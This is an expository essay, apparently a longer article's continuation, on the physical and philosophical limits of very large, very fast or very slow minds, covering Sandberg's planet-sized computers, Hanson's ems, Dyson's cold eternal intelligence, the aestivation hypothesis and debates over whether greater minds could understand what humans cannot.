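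A smaller version might be possible. Neutron stars exist, with masses up to two or three times the Sun's. Light crosses one in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a mind that filled it could bring its information together about a thousand times as often as a human does. Nobody knows whether nuclear matter can hold stable patterns and change them in a controlled way, as such a mind would need. Much of a neutron star is probably superfluid, which Sandberg considers a poor material for memory.

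| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delay between distant parts | 0.04 s | 660 s | less than 0.001 s |
| Nodes in Sandberg's paper | 5 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁹ | — |
| Nodes, recalculated | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2–6 × 10³³ | — |
| Operations per second in the paper | 10⁴⁹ | 10⁵¹ | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations per second, recalculated | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2–6 × 10⁴⁵ | none: it would be a black hole |
| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | none |
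| Main limits | carbon, strength of diamond, cooling | matter, sunlight | gravity |

### Bradbury's nested shells

In 1997 Robert Bradbury proposed a variation on Uranos that he called a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. It has several Dyson spheres nested around one star. The innermost sphere uses starlight to compute, and each of the others uses the waste heat from the sphere inside it, which is cooler at each step outward. The inner spheres could be nearly as hot as the star's surface, and the outermost nearly as cold as interstellar space.

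It may seem that each extra sphere adds free computing, because it uses energy that would otherwise go to waste. But suppose a sphere receives power *E* as heat at temperature *T*₁ and passes it on at *T*₂. It can turn at most *E*(1 − *T*₂/*T*₁) into useful work. If it spends that work on erasing bits at temperature *T*₂, it can erase

(*E*/*k* ln 2) × (1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁) bits per second.

When we add up the bits each sphere could erase, the intermediate temperatures cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost sphere, so one perfectly efficient sphere at the outermost temperature could erase just as many bits. Nesting would still help if real engines worked better over small temperature steps, or if different parts of the machine needed different temperatures.

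A colder outer sphere allows more erasures but has to be much larger. Sandberg calculates that the best temperature for a single sphere cooled by radiation is about 6 kelvin, which would place it 26 light-days from the Sun. If the matter available to Uranos were spread over a sphere that size, there would be about 30 milligrams per square metre, compared with 600 kilograms per square metre at the Earth's distance. A signal would take 52 days to cross the sphere.

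### The size of living things

Evolved bodies run into limits long before they reach the size of a planet. In the Nautilus article *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?*, the astronomer Gregory Laughlin notes that the largest known organism may be a honey fungus in Oregon about 4 kilometres across, but that known sentient life covers only about three orders of magnitude in size. An animal's weight grows as the cube of its length, while the strength of its bones depends on their cross-section and grows only as the square. On a planet with a tenth of the Earth's gravity, animals could be about ten times larger. But weak gravity can't raise the limit much further, because a planet with less than about a tenth of the Earth's mass can't keep its atmosphere.

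Animals also have to lose heat through their skin. Gregory Laughlin estimates that if a mammal needs at least one watt per kilogram to function, the largest possible mass is just over a million kilograms, several times that of a blue whale. A spherical animal of that mass would have to lose about 2,000 watts through each square metre of skin, which would be much easier in cold water than in air. A machine in space avoids some of these limits because it doesn't have to support its own weight and can spread out its radiators, but signals would still take time to cross it.

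Gregory Laughlin uses these delays to argue against very large minds. A signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond, so a human life is long enough for about two trillion crossings. If the brain and its neurons were ten times larger, with the same signal speed and lifespan, we would have a tenth as many thoughts. He claims that two trillion crossings of a brain the size of the solar system would take longer than the age of the universe, even at the speed of light. This isn't true if we measure the solar system by Neptune's orbit. Light crosses that in 8.3 hours, so two trillion crossings would take about two billion years, roughly a seventh of the age of the universe.

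Gregory Laughlin's argument works better for a galaxy. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so it has had time for only about 100,000 crossings since the galaxy formed. (Laughlin gives 10,000.) Signals can cross a human brain that many times in less than two minutes. He concludes that it's hard to imagine anything as complex as a human brain on a scale larger than a star. This follows if a thought has to involve the whole system, but not if most thinking happens in small regions.

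### Fast parts and a slow whole

Some people think that signal delays make giant minds pointless. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that advanced minds would become smaller and faster, and that civilisations would turn inwards instead of spreading into space. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner. It could converse only with minds in the same building, and a distant website would seem to take a day or two to respond. At a billion times human speed, a mind that brought its information together in the equivalent of our 0.1 seconds could be no more than 3 centimetres across.

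A small, fast mind also has to get rid of a lot of heat. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* imagines a community of minds a million times faster than ours, each using 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times the power of a brain, even with hardware 1,000 times as efficient. Each mind would need a litre of cooling water per second, so the deep ocean would be the best place for them. If signals between any two members had to arrive within what felt to them like a second, the community could have about 27 million members. Making the minds ten times faster would reduce that number a hundredfold.

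The case for small minds is strongest when the same number of operations could fit into less space, since the smaller machine would then finish sooner. But heat often prevents this. The quantum dot machine at 3% speed does 30 million times as much work as the fast one because it can be so much larger. Its designers would have to choose between quick answers and more total thinking. A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* points out that an electronic mind could slow down when it had to wait.

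Sandberg proposes layered minds as an answer to the problem of delays. The human brain is already layered to some extent. Fast low-level systems handle much of perception and movement, and slower systems made up of many of these step in when necessary. Conscious awareness can come several hundred milliseconds after the brain has started to act, but we still feel that we act in real time. Sandberg suggests that a mind with more layers could be much larger, with much longer delays, and its highest level would still seem unified to itself. This conjecture is based on one kind of brain, and nobody has built such a mind.

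Zeus is an example of how the layers might fit together. Its outer layer could be divided into about 50 trillion blocks, each 30 metres across. Each block would contain 10¹⁵ nodes, about as many as the synapses in a human brain, and could combine its information every 0.1 microseconds. A signal takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus, so all the blocks could still work together about ten times per second. A block running a million times faster than a human would do about 28 hours of its own thinking between these steps, so replies from the rest of Zeus would seem to take about a day. For Zeus as a whole, outside events would seem to happen at about the same speed as they do for us.

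Like a collective superintelligence, this arrangement suits work that divides into independent parts. The objection still holds for work in which each step must wait for the previous step's result to arrive from far away. A thousand such steps would take Zeus a minute if each signal had to cross the planet, while a single block could do a thousand steps internally in a ten-thousandth of a second. Whether Zeus, arranged this way, would have one experience or 50 trillion is a separate question.

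## How fast and for how long such beings could think

A mind small enough to avoid long signal delays could run much faster than a brain. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. Very slow minds are also possible, and they might think more in total because a cold, slow machine can use less energy on each thought.

### A world that barely moves

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a future society of brain emulations, or "ems", that run at many different speeds. He expects about 1,000 times human speed to be typical. In each day of clock time, such an em would get through 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. (Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives more than three years, which is slightly too high.)

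| Event | Clock time | At 1,000 times human speed | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels 15 km | 0.00005 s | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| A person blinks | 0.3 s | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| An apple falls one metre | 0.45 s | 7.5 minutes | 5 days |
| The Earth turns once | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

To the typical em, someone walking down the street would seem to move at about a snail's pace. To a being that thought a million times faster than a human, the walker would seem to take an hour to move 5 millimetres, which is slower than the tip of the hour hand on a wall clock. People, traffic and falling rain would all look frozen, and a rifle bullet would move about a millimetre per subjective second. The scene would also be dim, because the being's eyes would receive a millionth as much light as ours in each moment of experience. Full sunlight would seem about as faint as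 moonlight unless its eyes were more sensitive. It couldn't hear speech as sound, because one vibration of a human voice would seem to last more than an hour.

Hanson argues that a faster em would find it natural to control a proportionally smaller body. At 1,000 times human speed, the body would be a millimetre or two tall, and gravity would seem 1,000 times weaker. A fall from its own height would take about 0.019 seconds, which would feel like 19 seconds. At a million times, the matching body would be the size of a bacterium, so the mind would have to control it from somewhere else. Most of Hanson's ems avoid these problems by living and working in virtual worlds.

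He chose 1,000 for economic reasons. He told the podcast Future Thinkers that workers want to finish a long career before their skills become obsolete. In his scenario the economy might double every few weeks, so slow ems would see their jobs change too soon. Very fast ems would find it harder to talk to one another. Two typical ems can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, but at a million times human speed they would have to be within 15 metres.

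Physics allows a mind to run a million times faster than a human's, though it would take a lot of hardware. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, such a mind would need 10¹⁹–10²³ FLOP/s. Chips as efficient as Nvidia's B200 would draw between 2 megawatts and 22 gigawatts to provide that. Timing would also be difficult. A brain emulation that updated its neurons once per simulated millisecond would have to finish each update in a nanosecond, which is about two clock cycles on a modern chip.

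### Whether a faster mind has longer experiences

An em that runs a million times faster than a human could have a million times as many ideas per second. It is less clear whether a second of pain would also be a million times worse for it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed something like this in 2021 when they argued that digital minds could one day account for most of the world's well-being.

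The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts it in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long the person believes it lasted. Someone who has six minutes of pain and thinks it lasted five is no better off for the mistake, so any difference in welfare has to come from the experience itself. But an em that always ran fast would find its own speed normal. Mogensen therefore asks what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and whether two kinds of mind could differ permanently in the same way.

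Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips have each argued that time seems to slow when our thoughts speed up relative to the events we perceive. This fits reports from accidents, such as that of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour and who felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. If this theory is right, a fast em watching the physical world would feel time pass very slowly. In a virtual world sped up by the same factor as the em, time should feel normal, because the em's thoughts would keep their usual speed relative to its surroundings.

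Carla Merino-Rajme proposes instead that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it fills more of them. In a 2020 experiment that gives the idea of frames some support, Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two combined, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that a new frame had begun before the third shift. An em a million times faster would have a million times as many frames per second, even in a virtual world.

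The rate of experience may also vary between animals. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes per second, the pied flycatcher at 146, and some insects at 200–350. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* (2020), a report by Jason Schukraft, puts the chance of morally relevant differences in the rate of experience among animals at about 70%. Flicker tests are only indirect evidence of such differences, because they measure how finely an animal's vision divides time. In 2007, Chess Stetson and colleagues found that people overestimated how long a frightening free fall lasted, but found no sign that their vision became faster during it.

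Mogensen accepts that either theory might explain why time feels slow, but he denies that either kind of slowness makes pain worse in itself. Thinking faster during a pain doesn't obviously make it worse. Measuring pain by the number of frames also gives absurd results for a mind whose experience is continuous. If its whole waking day counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

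More frames might matter if our experience came in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, and a faster mind had shorter gaps. But if the bursts filled half of ordinary waking life, closing every gap would only double the pain. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, which supports Mogensen's view.

Many people find a thought experiment more convincing than these theories. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's brain throughout her life. After she dies, a computer reruns her whole life twice, once in under an hour and once over several decades. If a computer can be conscious, both copies have the same thoughts and memories, and neither can tell how fast she is running. So neither life seems to contain more pleasure or pain than the other.

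In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen replies that two experiences can be impossible to tell apart and still differ in value. For example, a constant pain lasting two seconds is surely worse than the same pain lasting one second, even though each instant *t* of the shorter pain can be paired with instant 2*t* of the longer one, and the two instants in every pair feel the same.

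This example differs from Simone's case because the longer pain would involve about twice as much brain activity in an ordinary person, whereas both of Simone's copies go through exactly the same steps. A reader of Mogensen's article also objects that slowing a computer's clock only lengthens the pauses between steps, and that a pause in which nothing happens should matter no more than time spent unconscious. If so, the two lives contain the same amount of experience even by clock time. The objection wouldn't apply to a machine in which each step itself took longer. Mogensen puts the chance that animals' rates of experience differ in a morally relevant way at 10–30%, but says his views on this aren't very stable.

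None of this affects how much thinking a fast or slow mind does in total, which physicists have tried to calculate for the distant future.

### Dyson's cold minds

Slowing a mind down can save money or energy. An em (an emulated human brain) running at half speed needs half as much computing power but just as much memory, so slowing it further stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems, as Katja Grace explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015), was a ten-billionth of human speed, at which an em running since the Big Bang would have experienced about 1.4 years.

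In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) gave a more ambitious reason for thinking slowly. He asked whether life with a finite supply of energy could continue forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. If consciousness depends on the particular matter in our heads, he thought, life will always need warmth and liquid water, and its energy will run out. He assumed instead that consciousness depends on structure, so that life could move into any suitable material, perhaps a cloud of charged dust. He admitted choosing this assumption because he was an optimist.

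Dyson then proposed a scaling law. Suppose we could copy a living creature with every energy in its body reduced by the same factor, and reduce the temperature of its surroundings by that factor too. Dyson assumed that the copy would be alive and feel exactly like the original, but that everything in it would happen more slowly by the same factor. This is plausible because quantum systems with less energy change more slowly, but nobody can test it on a living creature. Under this law, a being at temperature *T* has a total subjective time of

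*u* = *f* ∫ *T* d*t*,

where *f* is 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that a human at about 300 kelvin has one "moment of consciousness" each second. Its power use is

*P* = *kfQT*².

Here *Q* is the being's complexity, which Dyson defined as the entropy it produces in each moment. Power depends on the square of the temperature because a colder being has fewer moments per second and releases less heat in each.

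For a human, Dyson assumed 200 watts at 300 kelvin, which gives a *Q* of about 10²³ bits. The brain produces only 20 of those watts, which alone would give about 7 × 10²¹ bits.

The energy cost of one moment is *kQT*, so it falls in proportion to temperature. A being that used 200 joules per moment at 300 kelvin would use 100 joules at 150 kelvin and 50 at 75. If it could halve its temperature after every moment, it would need only

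200 + 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 400 joules

for an unlimited number of moments. The first would take one second, the next two seconds, then four, and so on. A real being would have to cool far more slowly, because running colder than the radiation that fills space takes a refrigerator. That radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin. But the being could still think forever on finite energy if its temperature fell faster than 1/√*t* and no faster than 1/*t*.

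### Hibernation

Dyson found that waste heat spoils this plan. The most heat that a being's electrons can radiate into space is proportional to *T*³. If the being halves its temperature, it produces a quarter of the heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Below some temperature it can't get rid of its heat. By Dyson's formula, this minimum is about

*T* = 0.007 × *Q*/*N* kelvin,

where *N* is the number of electrons in the radiator. (Dyson gives 10⁻¹² in place of 0.007, but this seems to be an arithmetical error.) He put humanity's total *Q* at 10³³ bits and the number of electrons in the Earth's biosphere at 10⁴², which makes the minimum about 7 × 10⁻¹² kelvin. A society at that temperature would use very little power, but it could never use less, so any finite store would eventually run out.

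Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society would think for only a fraction of the time and let its radiator keep losing heat while it slept. If this fraction fell in proportion to the temperature *T*, the average heat produced would fall as *T*³, at the same rate as the radiator's maximum output. In his example, the temperature falls as *t*^(−3/8). Total subjective time then grows without limit as *t*^(1/4), while the total energy used stays finite. The society would have to survive 10,000 times as long to think ten times as much.

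Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about four and a half hours, not the eight that Dyson stated.

An immortal being would eventually fill any digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms. Dyson suggested storing information instead in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, the being could measure the angle to more and more digits. This memory's capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, so the being could keep learning, but ever more slowly.

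### Broken alarm clocks

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that Dyson's plan fails in any universe that expands forever. They agree with him that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, but they don't think it could make that energy last forever.

Hibernating beings would need an alarm clock to wake them. The clock uses energy, and if it obeys the same scaling law as the beings it wakes, it also has a minimum working temperature. Even a clock that used no energy while it waited would eventually break, through chance or a quantum fluctuation, and nobody would be awake to repair it. Building more clocks would postpone the last failure, but a civilisation with finite matter could not prevent it.

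Very cold radiators also don't work the way Dyson assumed. A finite object's energy can't change by less than some minimum step. Once the thermal energy at the object's temperature is much smaller than that step, it radiates far less than Dyson's formula allows. A radiator could avoid this by growing, but that would cause other problems.

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument concerns the number of states a mind can be in. A mind that forgets something or gives off heat ends up in a lower energy state. To do this infinitely many times, it would need an infinite series of lower states, and no finite system has one. A perfectly reversible mind could run forever, but with finite memory it would have to repeat itself, and Krauss and Starkman don't think endless reshuffling of the same data counts as life.

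*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson responded by proposing analog computers, which use continuously varying quantities, instead of digital ones. This helps only if the machine can keep growing. Bekenstein's bound limits the number of states an analog system can have too, but the limit rises as the system gets larger. In a universe that expanded without a horizon, a growing machine might therefore keep gaining states. Nobody has shown how such a machine could stay intact and keep thinking.

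Even if Krauss and Starkman are right, the limit is far off. They estimate that the available energy could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### The coldest the universe can get

Accelerating expansion creates a further problem for Dyson's plan. In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. If its density stays constant, the expansion will settle at a fixed rate, *H*. Anything further away than *c*/*H*, or about 18 billion light-years, will then recede faster than light, so its signals will never reach us. This boundary is a horizon, and quantum theory predicts that it gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole's horizon does. The temperature of the radiation is

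*T* = ħ*H*/2π*k*,

or between 2 and 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The universe can't cool below this, and a refrigerator would use more energy than it saved. The radiation can't serve as a power supply either, because everything else would be at the same temperature.

A lowest temperature sets a minimum energy for each moment, so a finite energy supply allows only a finite, though huge, number of moments. By Dyson's scaling law, a human moment that uses 200 joules at 300 kelvin would use 1.8 × 10⁻³⁰ joules at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, one joule would sustain nearly 2 × 10²² years of subjective time.

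A being that cold would probably run out of time before it ran out of energy. Each of its moments would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ years. Some theories predict that protons decay, though experiments suggest that this takes at least about 10³⁴ years. If they decayed after 10³⁴ years, the being would have had time for about 90 years of human experience. In that case, it would do better to run warmer and use more of its energy.

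Recent measurements have made the lowest temperature less certain. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. Combined with other data, its results favoured weakening dark energy over a constant density by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova observations the researchers included. Later that year, recalibrating the supernova data behind the 4.2 figure reduced it to 3.2. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

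If dark energy keeps weakening towards zero, the horizon will keep growing and its temperature will fall without limit. That would remove one objection to Dyson's plan, but the objections about broken clocks and the finite number of states would remain. If dark energy's density instead became negative enough, the universe could stop expanding and collapse, and Dyson found that a collapsing universe allows only a finite amount of thought. We can't determine which of these will happen from the measurements, because they describe only how dark energy behaved in the past. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that the many models of dark energy contradict one another and that life eventually dies out in most of them.

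### Waiting for the cold

If thinking takes less energy in a colder universe, a civilisation might be able to think more by saving its energy for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses this idea to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. The oldest ones may have collected their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

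The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature. "That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" calculates that the radiation filling space will cool from about 3 kelvin to its lowest temperature, 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, in about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Converting the mass of the Earth to energy in that era would allow more erasures than converting the whole observable universe would now. A civilisation that slept until then would not experience the wait. Even with reversible computing, it would still have to erase the records of its errors.

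The full gain of 10³⁰ is unrealistic, partly because a civilisation's own waste heat keeps it warm. In one of the paper's examples, a civilisation 160 million light-years in radius uses up the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies within 10³³ years, before its protons decay. It would run at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin, so waiting would bring a gain of only about 360,000 over running at today's temperature. In the case that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, the civilisation lasts far longer and runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, for a gain of about 270 million.

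In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel reply that there is no reason to wait yet. A civilisation can put the entropy from its erasures into any matter that has room for more, whereas the aestivation argument is based on the assumption that this entropy has to go into the radiation that fills space.

For example, an engine running between a kilogram of water at 350 kelvin and another at 280 can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the cooler water. By the time both reach 315 kelvin and the engine stops, the machine can have erased up to about 5 × 10²⁴ bits. The temperature of space doesn't affect this number, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't increase it. The universe is full of matter at different temperatures, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that civilisations can use these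 differences now without giving up any later gain.

They agree that waiting would help after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. Only the difference between this matter and the radiation in space would then remain. If the matter is at temperature *T*₁, the radiation is at *T*₂, and the matter takes *C* joules to warm by one kelvin, the civilisation can erase at most

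(*C*/*k* ln 2) × (*T*₁/*T*₂ − 1 − ln(*T*₁/*T*₂)) bits.

If *T*₁ is 300 kelvin, waiting for the radiation to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.003 kelvin would raise this about a thousandfold. A civilisation that kept its matter at the same temperature as the cooling radiation would gain almost nothing after its first round of erasures, because it would never build up a large temperature difference between the two.

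Bennett and colleagues add that the radiation also thins as the universe expands, so it absorbs heat more slowly, and that no insulation is perfect. They don't know whether waiting would still be worthwhile in a model that included these effects.

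## Whether greater minds would differ in kind or only in degree

A mind that ran a million times faster than ours, or lasted a trillion years, might still think only thoughts that humans could also reach, in which case it would differ from us only in degree. It would differ in kind if it could understand something that no human could, however long we took and whatever help we had. The limits on speed, memory and energy don't settle which of these differences physics permits, because they restrict how many operations a mind can perform, not what it can achieve with them.

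### Universal computers

The case that greater minds would differ only in degree starts with Alan Turing's work in 1936. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape by following a fixed table of rules. He then showed that one such machine, called universal, can imitate all the others if its tape starts with a description of the machine to imitate. Phones and supercomputers are also universal, apart from their finite memories, so a phone with enough time and storage can compute anything that a supercomputer can. So can a person with a pencil and enough time and paper, because following the rules takes no ingenuity.

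No known physical process computes anything beyond this. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the usual reasoning:

1. As far as we know, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics.
2. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system.
3. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer.
4. So an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute whatever any physical system can.

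This conclusion is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which hasn't been proved. Physicists don't yet have a theory of quantum gravity, and the thesis would be false if physics were non-computable, as Penrose proposes. But if the thesis is true, no arrangement of matter can compute a function that a human with unlimited time and paper couldn't. Exotic physics could only reduce the number of steps, as quantum computers do when they factor large numbers.

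### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch goes further and claims that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any being could understand. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the main passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch argues that if another being's advantage is speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If its advantage is something no computer could supply, he argues, then believing in it amounts to believing in the supernatural, because we could attribute anything to a realm that only superhumans can explain.

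In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considers whether a greater mind might have special hardware that we lack. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight. The missing part normally works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so an implant that computed the same signals could replace it. By the same reasoning, an implant could give us whatever another being gets from its special hardware.

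Deutsch guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron, because he thinks apes mainly lack the right program. Deutsch (2019) traces this program to our ancestors' ability to copy complex behaviour they had never seen before, which meant guessing what the behaviour was for. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses isn't enough for this, because someone must first think of the right guess. He believes that humans gained this kind of creativity in a single jump, and that there is probably no higher level to jump to.

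The weak point is the step from computing to explaining. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but explaining something new means finding the program, and human brains might search for explanations in a way that always misses some. Computing something also isn't the same as understanding it. One participant in the online discussion says he could probably compute A(5,5), a famously enormous number, by applying its definition over and over in an endless notebook, but that this has little to do with understanding the result.

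The comparison with the supernatural doesn't help either. Electrons aren't supernatural, even though monkeys can't understand them. Deutsch assumes that if humans can't explain something, nobody can, but that is what he and Rees disagree about.

Patel asks whether the claim is true even of all humans. He cites a survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that so many people can't all have defective brains, so they must lack the relevant culture or motivation, like someone who never gets round to learning Mandarin. Patel objects that identical twins get similar IQ scores even when different families raise them. Deutsch suggests that some unknown trait might lead adults to treat both twins alike. Such a trait may exist, but nobody has identified one, and genetic differences between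 brains are a simpler explanation.

### Wolfram's principle

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram proposes a similar ceiling as a new law of nature. Many of his examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that turn black or white according to a fixed rule about their neighbours' colours. Even extremely simple ones can be universal, such as rule 110, which has only eight entries in its table. Under Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, nothing in the universe can perform more sophisticated computations than a universal system, and almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple reaches that level. His main evidence for the ceiling is that simple programs make good models of many natural systems, which is encouraging but far from a proof.

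In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram concludes that the swirling patterns in a planet's atmosphere perform computations as sophisticated as those of human brains, though he accepts that the weather has no humanlike purposes.

If Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is right, a greater mind's computations can't be more sophisticated than ours, but ours are no more sophisticated than a storm's. A measure that ranks a storm equal to a mathematician leaves out most of what we mean by intelligence, so two minds could still differ enormously in the problems they can solve. The principle also implies that someone could in theory translate between any two minds, but Wolfram leaves open how far anyone could do this in practice.

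### Cognitive closure

The best-known case for a difference in kind is the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't, and a human things that a monkey can't. Minds are products of biology, so he sees no reason to expect ours to be able to understand everything.

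McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas can only be copies of what it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never understand why water boils or iron rusts. It might still notice that these things need explaining, and would then remain puzzled forever.

He thinks we are in the same position with consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious.
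2. Looking inwards shows us our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
3. Looking at the brain shows us more and more of its physical workings, but never how they produce experience.
4. We have no other way of forming the concept we need, so the explanation is closed to us, though a different kind of mind might understand it.

He adds that a complete theory would tell us what a bat's sonar feels like to the bat, which he believes we can't conceive.

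Boudry, Vlerick and Edis reply in *The end of science?* (2020) that McGinn conflates two kinds of limit. We might be unable to produce a correct theory of something, or we might produce one but be unable to imagine what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry made the same distinction in the title of an earlier paper, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

Their example is a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but its properties are easy to work out. Moving a square in a third direction produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. Each of the cube's eight corners has a starting point and an end point, so the tesseract has 16 corners. Quantum mechanics is a more important example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, yet many of them find it bewildering. Our bewilderment about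 consciousness is therefore only weak evidence that we will never have a correct theory of it.

Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn considers only a single, unaided brain. Film can detect X-rays that our eyes can't. Physicists collectively understand how they discovered the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist understands every detail. Boudry and colleagues challenge anyone who believes in permanent mysteries to show that no combination of instruments, computers, mathematics and collaborators could ever help. They demand too much, since nobody could check every combination, and they haven't shown that some combination always works. They think science is more likely to slow down gradually than to reach a point it can't get past.

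### The chimpanzee comparison

A chimpanzee couldn't learn quantum theory even with a library and a million years of study. Yet the physical difference between its brain and ours is fairly modest, since the human cortex has only about twice as many neurons. So at least once, a modest change in a brain has made it possible to learn subjects that couldn't be learned before.

Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence assumes that this could happen again. *Superintelligence 5* explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Deutsch thinks it can't, because universality is a threshold. Once a computer is universal, better parts only make it faster or give it more memory.

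One past jump is poor evidence for either view. The comparison also leaves out our ability to state questions we can't yet answer, an important ability that chimpanzees lack. We can write these questions down, then build tools or recruit other people to help. This gives us far more chances to reach a difficult idea, but it doesn't guarantee success, since McGinn's imaginary mind could also state problems that it couldn't solve.

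Bostrom thinks the gap might not be permanent. A fast mind, a large group of minds and a qualitatively better mind could each eventually create the other two, so he regards them as having the same "indirect reach". A human who thought fast enough might design a mind that could understand things we can't, but wouldn't necessarily understand those things.

### A proof too long to follow

Imagine a proof with a billion lines, each a formula of 10,000 symbols. Anna checks one symbol per second, eight hours a day. She would need

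(10⁹ × 10⁴)/(28,800 × 365) ≈ 950,000 years.

Every step applies a rule she knows, so in principle she can follow the proof. But she can't hold even one line in her mind. If she lived long enough to finish, she would know that the theorem is true but might have no idea why.

Deutsch would answer that Anna lacks only speed and memory. With enough of both, she might take in the whole proof as easily as we do a ten-line one. This seems right, but it makes his claim weaker than it sounds. One participant in the online discussion accepts that a gradually upgraded version of himself might come to understand anything, but says that this version still couldn't explain everything to him as he is now. Deutsch's claim is then mainly about what humans could become, and it allows for beings that understand many things no unaided human ever will.

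A better argument that greater minds would differ only in degree is that mathematicians rarely read proofs symbol by symbol. They invent concepts that pack many steps into one, so a billion lines might shrink to a page that Anna could understand in an afternoon. But some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, even in systems that allow new definitions. This is because no computable formula gives a maximum length for a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem. If there were such a formula, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by testing every proof up to that length, and Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement.

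Computers already produce proofs that nobody can read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no set such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5², is all one colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which Anna would need 19 million years to read at one byte per second. A greater mind might see a simple reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825, or there might be no simple reason.

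### When degree decides what anyone understands

Computer scientists can precisely describe differences of degree that are too large to overcome. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some gaps in quantity are so large that we should treat them as differences in quality. His example is the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

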